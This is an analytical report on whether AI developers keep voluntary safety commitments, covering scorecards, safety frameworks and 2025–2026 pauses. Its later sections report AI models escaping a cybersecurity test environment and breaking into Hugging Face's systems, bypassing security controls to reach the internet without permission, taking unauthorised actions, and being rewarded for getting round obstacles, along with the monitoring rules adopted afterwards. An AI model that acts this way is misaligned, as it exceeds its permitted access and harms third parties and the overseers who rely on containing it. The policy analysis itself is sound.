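Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied why some companies keep their promises to police themselves and others don't, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

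Close surveillance helped and explicit threats didn't, probably because a company that signs under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and signing achieves that. A company that expects regular inspections can't satisfy inspectors just by signing. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

*Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) reports that the same researchers also studied a self-policing programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. On average, facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But the researchers found clear improvement only at facilities with clean records, and no evidence of it at those with a history of violations.

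Self-regulation therefore seems to work best for the companies that need it least. It still helps with pollution, because every tonne that a good company doesn't emit is a gain. But someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, so if four developers out of five keep their promises, the public may get much less than four-fifths of the benefit.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

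The table compares the two industries with frontier developers on the conditions that seem to have mattered. The first five are commonly proposed, and the sixth comes from King and Lenox's comparison.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers before 2005 | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | No | At the frontier only |
| Shared fate | Strong | Mostly reputation | Partly |
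| Inspection by peers | Yes | Voluntary, from 1996 | Rare and by invitation |
| Power to expel or punish | Yes, through the regulator | On paper | Very little |
| A regulator behind the scheme | Yes | Not for the codes | Weak in the US |
| Little competition | Yes | No | No |

One company's failure can hurt its rivals. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents at one US chemical company harmed others, that this harm grew after a major crisis, and that it shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. AI companies also seem to share a reputation, since most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll distrusted their leaders as a group. But a shared reputation gives companies a reason to look safe, which they can do without being safe. King and Lenox make this point by comparing chemical companies with fishermen. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish,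 whereas a chemical association can protect its members by changing public opinion. A developer may also gain customers when a rival's model causes a scandal.

**Inspection by peers.** In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models and published the results, so rivals can inspect each other if they want to. These tests were much narrower than an INPO inspection, in which visitors watch how people run the plant. King and Lenox could compare companies only because US law forced factories to report their emissions, and they doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries. Their study would be hard to repeat for AI because there is no comparable public register of misuse by developer.

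**Power to expel or punish.** The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could in principle expel a member. But a developer doesn't need to belong to it to sell a model, so expulsion would do little more than embarrass the company. Harsher penalties might be illegal, because competition law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. This is a problem for the strong version of self-regulation, which relies on punishing free riders to keep the honest majority in line. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if the remaining few are forced to.

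One check is whether a regulator stands behind the scheme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects US reactors and can shut one down for poor safety. No US agency does the same for frontier AI developers, although the EU and some US states can fine them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* counts campaign groups as another possible source of discipline, and says good schemes have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. An AI scheme would need such a forum more than most, because a rule about dangerous abilities can be out of date within months.

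Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which should make agreement easier. If each of five developers is 90% likely to keep a promise, and they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. With 20 developers, it is 12%. But the companies at the frontier aren't the only ones that matter, because others publish strong open-weight models.

These models also escape many of the usual controls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews arguments that oversight built around a few large cloud companies leaves open-weight models ungoverned, since people can run them elsewhere. Foreign developers are still partly within reach. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But such commitments are easier to sign than to enforce, and a US industry body would find it very hard to inspect a laboratory in Beijing.

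An outsider that is certain to go fast also changes everyone else's incentives. In the versions of the game where care depends on trust, *p* falls to zero and care is no longer the better choice. A penalty above 1 still gives the companies it covers a reason to take care, whatever the rival does, but they will lose some business to the outsider, and the misuse may move there too.

How badly this damages self-regulation depends on the kind of misuse. For fraud, fake personas and political persuasion, the condition that only a few firms are involved no longer holds, because these need only a moderately capable model, such as the small open-weight one in the British persuasion experiments. Finding new flaws in the software that banks share takes a more capable model, so restraint by a handful of companies can still give defenders some time to fix the flaws, though possibly not much. Adrian and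 colleagues note that OpenAI announced competing cybersecurity models shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

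## Scoring companies against their published promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept them. If AI companies respond to incentives as chemical makers did, they will probably do best on promises that cost little or help sales, and worst on those that mainly protect strangers.

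Outsiders can check a promise only if the company states what it will do, by when, and what would count as having done it. For example, anyone can check a promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 by looking for the document. Most of what AI companies have promised is closer to "protect children", which includes none of these details, so graders have had to supply them.

### Turning eight commitments into 30 questions

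*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions ("indicators") and scored 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Leaks and news reports didn't count, so companies partly controlled their scores by choosing what to publish.

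Scoring the commitments took a lot of interpretation. For example, companies "commit generally" to several good causes in the seventh commitment, which the researchers turned into four questions.

| Question | What earned the point | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company empower its trust and safety team? | A named team with documented resources or authority | Only Google and Inflection passed. Adobe failed, despite having an AI ethics engineering team |
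| Does it advance AI safety research? | Research or tools for safeguards and safety tests | Scale AI passed with a test of knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. Adobe's research on fairness didn't count |
| Does it advance privacy? | Work on privacy risks from users' prompts or stored data | Salesforce passed with a tool that reduces the personal information in prompts |
| Does it protect children? | Work with child protection groups, or tools against exploitation | Meta passed for its partnerships with two such groups |

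Meta kept its point for protecting children even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment gave no way to weigh it against the company's other conduct. The same commitment includes work to "proactively manage the risks of AI". This part is the closest to preventing misuse, but it was too vague to get its own question.

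Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. If they had answered at random, with the same share of yeses as in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 cases by discussion, an average of seven per company. Small differences between companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, therefore mean little.

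### What the companies scored

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, at 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label or watermark AI-made images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
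| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find out what harm it could do) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights (the trained parameters) | 3 | 23% |

Red-teaming, rewarding people who report flaws, and protecting model weights probably do the most to prevent serious misuse. Companies earned 30% of the available points on the eight questions about these measures, compared with 62% on the other 22. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also how it advertises them. These results are roughly what one would expect given the companies' incentives.

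In their summary, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 companies at zero. The data-analysis company Palantir is counted among those zeros but has full marks in the detailed scores. Using the detailed score raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either average is worrying, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. But some of the zeros are less damning than they look. Meta gives away the weights of its main models, so it has less to protect after release, and any company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

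The 92% for watermarking is too high because eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce images or audio, and they got all four points automatically. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%, and Anthropic's score from 80% to 77%.

OpenAI's score of 83% is also a weaker measure of misuse prevention than it seems. Two of the five points the company missed were for a programme to detect insider threats and for empowering its trust and safety team. Both matter more for preventing misuse than a course in AI skills for teachers, but each question counts equally.

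### What a score of 53% leaves open

A low score may mean that a company kept its promise but didn't publish the evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, since the promises were public and meant to earn public trust. That seems a reasonable way to put pressure on companies, but the 53% figure measures documented compliance, and actual compliance may be higher.

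Actual compliance may also be worse than the score suggests, because a yes-or-no question can't measure quality. A company that spends a weekend attacking its model gets the same point as one that spends six months, if their documents cover the same subjects. Companies' own claims are even less reliable. Meta cited its published model documents as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information on risks, but the promise was to share it with governments and other companies. Salesforce pointed to a scheme that pays people who find bugs, without saying whether the scheme covered its AI.

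It is hardest to establish whether the promises changed anything. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their data can't show what the companies would have done anyway. Many companies were already red-teaming their models before they signed. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so companies had strictly promised nothing about weaker models they released.

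The journalist Melissa Heikkilä independently found a similar pattern when she asked the first seven signatories, a year after they signed, what they had done, as Wang and colleagues recount. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Her evidence came from the companies' replies, so it can't show whether the promises caused the progress either.

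### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade body, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. A supporter of self-regulation could take this as evidence that an industry body works.

Part of the gap comes from two questions on which membership alone earned points, one about sharing information with other companies and one about belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Leaving out both questions shrinks the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it needs another explanation.

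The most likely explanation is that the White House wrote the commitments with these companies in mind. All six Forum members were among the first seven signatories, and the promises suit a company that builds frontier models and employs people to document them much better than they suit Salesforce. Because the early signatories and the Forum members are nearly the same companies, it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effect of signing early. Only Inflection signed in July 2023 without joining the Forum, and it scored 37%, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024, so its score isn't a fair test.

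The Forum may still have helped. It has published technical reports on how to carry out voluntary commitments. Its four founding members also averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later, scored 67% each. That gap could exist because membership gradually improved companies' practices or because the most careful companies founded the Forum.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

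At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was much easier to check. According to the UK government's summary, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies signed later.

A complete framework works roughly like this:

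1. It names the abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or an attacker to break into a power grid.
2. It sets a threshold for each ability.
3. It says how and when the company will test whether a model has crossed the threshold.
4. It lists the safeguards that a model needs once it has, both against misuse by customers and against theft of the weights.
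5. It says what the company will do if the safeguards aren't ready, such as delaying release or stopping training.
6. It says who decides, and who checks the decision.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by March 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The count was still twelve, or 60% of the 20 signatories, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

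Even so, this is better evidence than the White House scores that a voluntary promise can change behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the promise can't explain those. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Some may have been anticipating European law, but a clear task with a deadline probably helped.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Suppose a framework says that a company won't release a model that "significantly" helps novices make a weapon. If tests show that the model raises the share of novices who complete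 a key step from 10% to 25% (invented figures), the company can still call the increase insignificant. If the framework had capped that share at 20% in advance, the company would have much less room to argue.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card, also found that thresholds are rarely numerical. It gave Anthropic's framework the best grade, a B−, for its detailed definitions, tiers of risk and outside reviews. OpenAI got a C+, partly because its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. Google DeepMind (C) hasn't made clear who can stop a release. Meta (C−) analysed possible threats well but kept its thresholds secret and gave its board no power over releases. xAI (D) has thresholds but no procedure for using them to decide whether to release a model.

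Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework in September 2023 and version 3.4 less than three years later, with seven other versions in between. Checking whether a company kept its promise therefore requires knowing which version applied at the time. Some revisions added detail, but several companies have also weakened earlier promises to pause.

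Lawmakers can still build on the frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' documents with a draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. It found relevant text from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures. This doesn't show that any company complied, but it makes the measures harder to dismiss as impractical.

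### The election pledge

Twenty-seven technology companies pledged at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their eight commitments included assessing the risks of their models, detecting and labelling fakes, and telling the public what they were doing. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, TikTok and the chip designer Arm.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed the results of the pledge using the companies' own reports. The companies had three chances to describe their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update for the pledge's website and a request from the Brennan Center. The Center used each company's best answer to rate each commitment that applied to it as met, partly met or showing no progress.

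About 85% of the companies replied to the senator, but fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, their reports addressed about two-thirds of the commitments. Google gave specifics, such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation, without saying what they had done.

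This assessment is more lenient than Wang and colleagues' in an important way, because the Brennan Center accepted whatever companies told it. The results therefore show how willing companies were to report on a pledge that included a promise of transparency, but not how many fakes they stopped. The lack of a decisive deepfake in 2024 does not show that the pledge succeeded either, since ordinary scepticism and the limited effect of most political messages could explain it just as well. The Brennan Center asked that any future pledge include independent audits paid for from a common fund.

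### Two report cards

Two indexes grade AI companies repeatedly, so they can also show a direction of change.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-maker Midjourney got 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or any steps they take to reduce those risks.

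The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in the latest index. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions, added companies that disclose little and, unlike the year before, scored companies that hadn't submitted a report. But the scores of individual companies also fell, by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. Harder questions probably explain the small falls better than the large ones. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but didn't in 2025.

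The Future of Life Institute's index puts less weight on disclosure and more on expert judgement. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Staff collected public documents and sent a survey, which five companies answered. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The reviewers could therefore judge quality, which Wang and colleagues couldn't do, but the result is harder to reproduce, especially as individual grades are confidential.

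Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The previous edition covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Of those, only Meta has since improved, from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept their grades, while OpenAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), xAI and DeepSeek fell.

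Some of these changes mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, and would have kept that grade if at most three reviewers had each raised one of their grades by one step. xAI's fall to an F is more informative. It stopped answering the survey, and reviewers criticised it over the misuse of its chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexual images of real people, including children. However, the institute had only just added an indicator for serious incidents, so part of the fall may reflect stricter criteria.

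The overall grades also mix misuse with other dangers. Every company got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, in "existential safety", which mostly concerns losing control of future systems. Without that area, Anthropic would get a B− and OpenAI a C+.

### Where the graders disagree

The table sets the results side by side for seven companies. (The 2026 accord, a newer set of promises, came too late for any of these graders.)

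| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework | Transparency index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | Middle group, down 14 | C, down from C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | Middle group, down 5 | C+, unchanged |
| Google | 77% | Published | Middle group, down 6 | C, unchanged |
| Meta | 67% | Published | Middle group, down 29 | D+, up from D |
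| IBM | 53% | Summary only | 95 out of 100 | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | 14 out of 100 | F, down from D |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None | Bottom group, down 37 | F, first grade |

IBM's results differ most clearly between the two indexes. It is by far the most open of these companies, but it documented only about half of the White House promises and never wrote a proper safety framework. A company can be open about its training data without working to prevent misuse, and IBM's customers are mostly businesses, which may demand documentation more than the public does. Meta disclosed less about its models but wrote a more detailed safety framework. Results are more consistent at the bottom, where xAI and Mistral did badly on both indexes.

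The Forum's members topped the White House scores, but the five of them in the transparency index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, an index can push the worst companies up to average but won't push the leaders much further.

Most of the graders have a stake in the argument. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and two of its 37 indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a call it organised to prohibit superintelligence. Two of its reviewers founded campaign groups. The Brennan Center wants binding rules. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the White House scoring and the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, although his colleagues say the index's scores were final by then.

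The graders are also less independent of each other than they appear. Rishi Bommasani worked on the same two studies as Klyman. SaferAI, which produced the assessment on 65 criteria, gave the Future of Life Institute indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, though not grades. When these sources agree that the frameworks are vague, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Still, anyone can read the frameworks and see that few of the thresholds are numerical.

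None of these scores measures how often people misuse a company's models, just as Responsible Care's audits didn't measure emissions. The transparency index comes closest, because it gives companies credit for disclosing misuse incidents and how often they enforce their rules on users. But Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose less about how people use their models after release than about most other topics.

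## Watching what companies do when a promise becomes costly

A company can raise most of these scores with little effort by publishing documents. Keeping a promise is harder when it means delaying a release or letting a rival get ahead. Frontier developers have faced several such choices since 2025. In some cases they weakened the promise. In others they gave up time or money, occasionally without having promised anything.

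### Retreats in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, which in practice means relaxing them. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

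A reasonable argument for this clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a careless company, a second company that refuses them prevents much less harm and still loses customers. But the clause ties OpenAI's promised minimum to that of its least careful serious rival. Suppose safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's stood at 8. A rival that released a dangerous model at 3 would allow OpenAI to drop to just above 3, provided OpenAI judged the extra risk to be small. It would make that judgement just when it stood to gain from relaxing the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as a risk to test for under the framework and left it to the rules for users.

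Google's lapse that spring was smaller. In 2023 it had promised the White House to report publicly on the abilities and limits of every significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without such a report. Google published a short one 22 days later, after journalists had asked where it was. It explained the delay by saying the model was still experimental, and said it had already tested it for safety. If it had, keeping the promise would have required little more than writing up the results sooner or releasing the model three weeks later.

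From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Time magazine, the company would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

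Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and improving the rest, but openly acknowledged the competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

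This argument follows the logic of the two-developer game, in which a careful company with a fast rival earns nothing. It may be correct, but every leading developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them ever pauses. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By its own account, the difference since then was that the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

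Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. A published promise at least makes a retreat visible, so some went too far in concluding that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic lists its earlier versions and publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so anyone can see what it removed. But this visibility doesn't guarantee that a company will keep a promise it can cancel once it becomes inconvenient.

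### Withholding Mythos Preview

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back a model that it could have sold, although its policy didn't require it to. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

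Anthropic therefore gave up public sales of its best model, though nobody outside the company knows how much those sales would have been worth. The decision also brought it a lot of publicity and closer ties with some very large customers. Still, this is the clearest case of a frontier developer holding back a product because of the risk of misuse, and Anthropic did so before any known attack with the model.

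The restriction gave defenders about five months. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, its next model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated this ability "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that ten days later Astra was already on the market and demand for it was straining OpenAI's computers.

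Defenders had trouble using the time. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%, although some repairs may be missing from the ledger. Anthropic continued the Mythos line the same month, introducing Claude Mythos 5.2 alongside a new public model, Claude Fable 5.2.

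### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and other organisations. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse, but it tested whether OpenAI would accept a delay for safety.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. The New York Times reported this on 29 September after seeing the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the company,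 reads it as proof of greed. The emails are much better evidence than later recollections, though the two anonymous employees may not know everything their executives did.

OpenAI's own technical report describes a different failure, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen models using the internet when they weren't allowed to. The company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended.

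Both accounts can be true. Staff may have misread the alert in June because executives had set a schedule that left little room to stop. But OpenAI can't easily excuse the wider failure as clear only in hindsight, because it could have known that its models were capable of this. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already pointed to this capability.

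### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI became more cautious after the incident. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

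The new rules are also more specific than most safety promises. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). Under this rule, the June alert would probably have stopped the test unless staff could rule out a real problem.

Outsiders could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's August pause kept an existing promise or only slowed work that the company had promised to halt. OpenAI's framework said it would halt further development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have such abilities. It tightened its security and paused some of the training, but smaller-scale training continued, and Astra was on sale within five weeks.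 OpenAI was also preparing to rewrite the framework.

Anthropic responded that it didn't need such a pause, because its safeguards prevented the behaviour that had made one necessary at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, however, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

In September an internal OpenAI model bypassed security controls and accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but was too likely to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal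 reported the delay before OpenAI confirmed it.

The pauses also had some benefits for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the new focus on safety would have downsides but thought maintaining confidence in US developers justified them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August, and the GPT-6.1 announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and Siddiqui reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. If it could serve customers with chips idled by the September pause, pausing cost it less than usual.

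Anthropic made its biggest sacrifice in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, when it delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to protect the trained parameters better against theft and improve the model's behaviour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, or between about 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

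The public learned of the delay from Amodei's essay on 30 November, after the delay had begun. Outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have started, or whether the company would have been ready. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also made a new promise to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models. The specific number of days makes this promise clearer than most, but Anthropic decides which models count, and only its staff can see when the research begins.

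Some critics think these delays are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China. That disagreement is mostly about whether people can keep control of future AI. For misuse, even a short delay can help if developers use it to secure their models against theft or give defenders time to repair software.

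### Keeping cryptographic findings secret

In July 2026 Anthropic published details of two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Its researchers had found them with Mythos Preview. One attack weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stressed that neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

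Anthropic and OpenAI later found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet, and this time they kept the details secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, they wrote that they had told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026; Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

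By keeping the details secret, the companies gave up some scientific credit but probably few sales. Since both did it, neither lost ground to the other, which makes this much easier than pausing alone. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, also asked them to pause their cryptography research. That would have been a bigger sacrifice, and the statement announced no pause. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is serious, because defenders can't replace a broken cipher until someone tells them it is broken, but it also supports what the companies already wanted to do.

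The case is hard to judge because the companies won't publish exactly when they found the weaknesses, so no outsider can check how promptly they told the government.

### Resignations and open statements

A researcher who resigns from a frontier developer usually gives up a large salary and often shares, so resigning in warning costs more than signing a letter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening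 its controls and slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism matters especially here because outsiders use the safety reports, among other documents, to grade OpenAI. But a few resignations can't show what most employees think, since satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying. Resignations may also make a company less careful. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many did, executives would face fewer objections from inside, although the departures might increase outside pressure on them.

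On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment. The statement received more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both prominent safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have wanted the same remedy. The signatures show that many people share the criticism, but they aren't evidence that it is correct.

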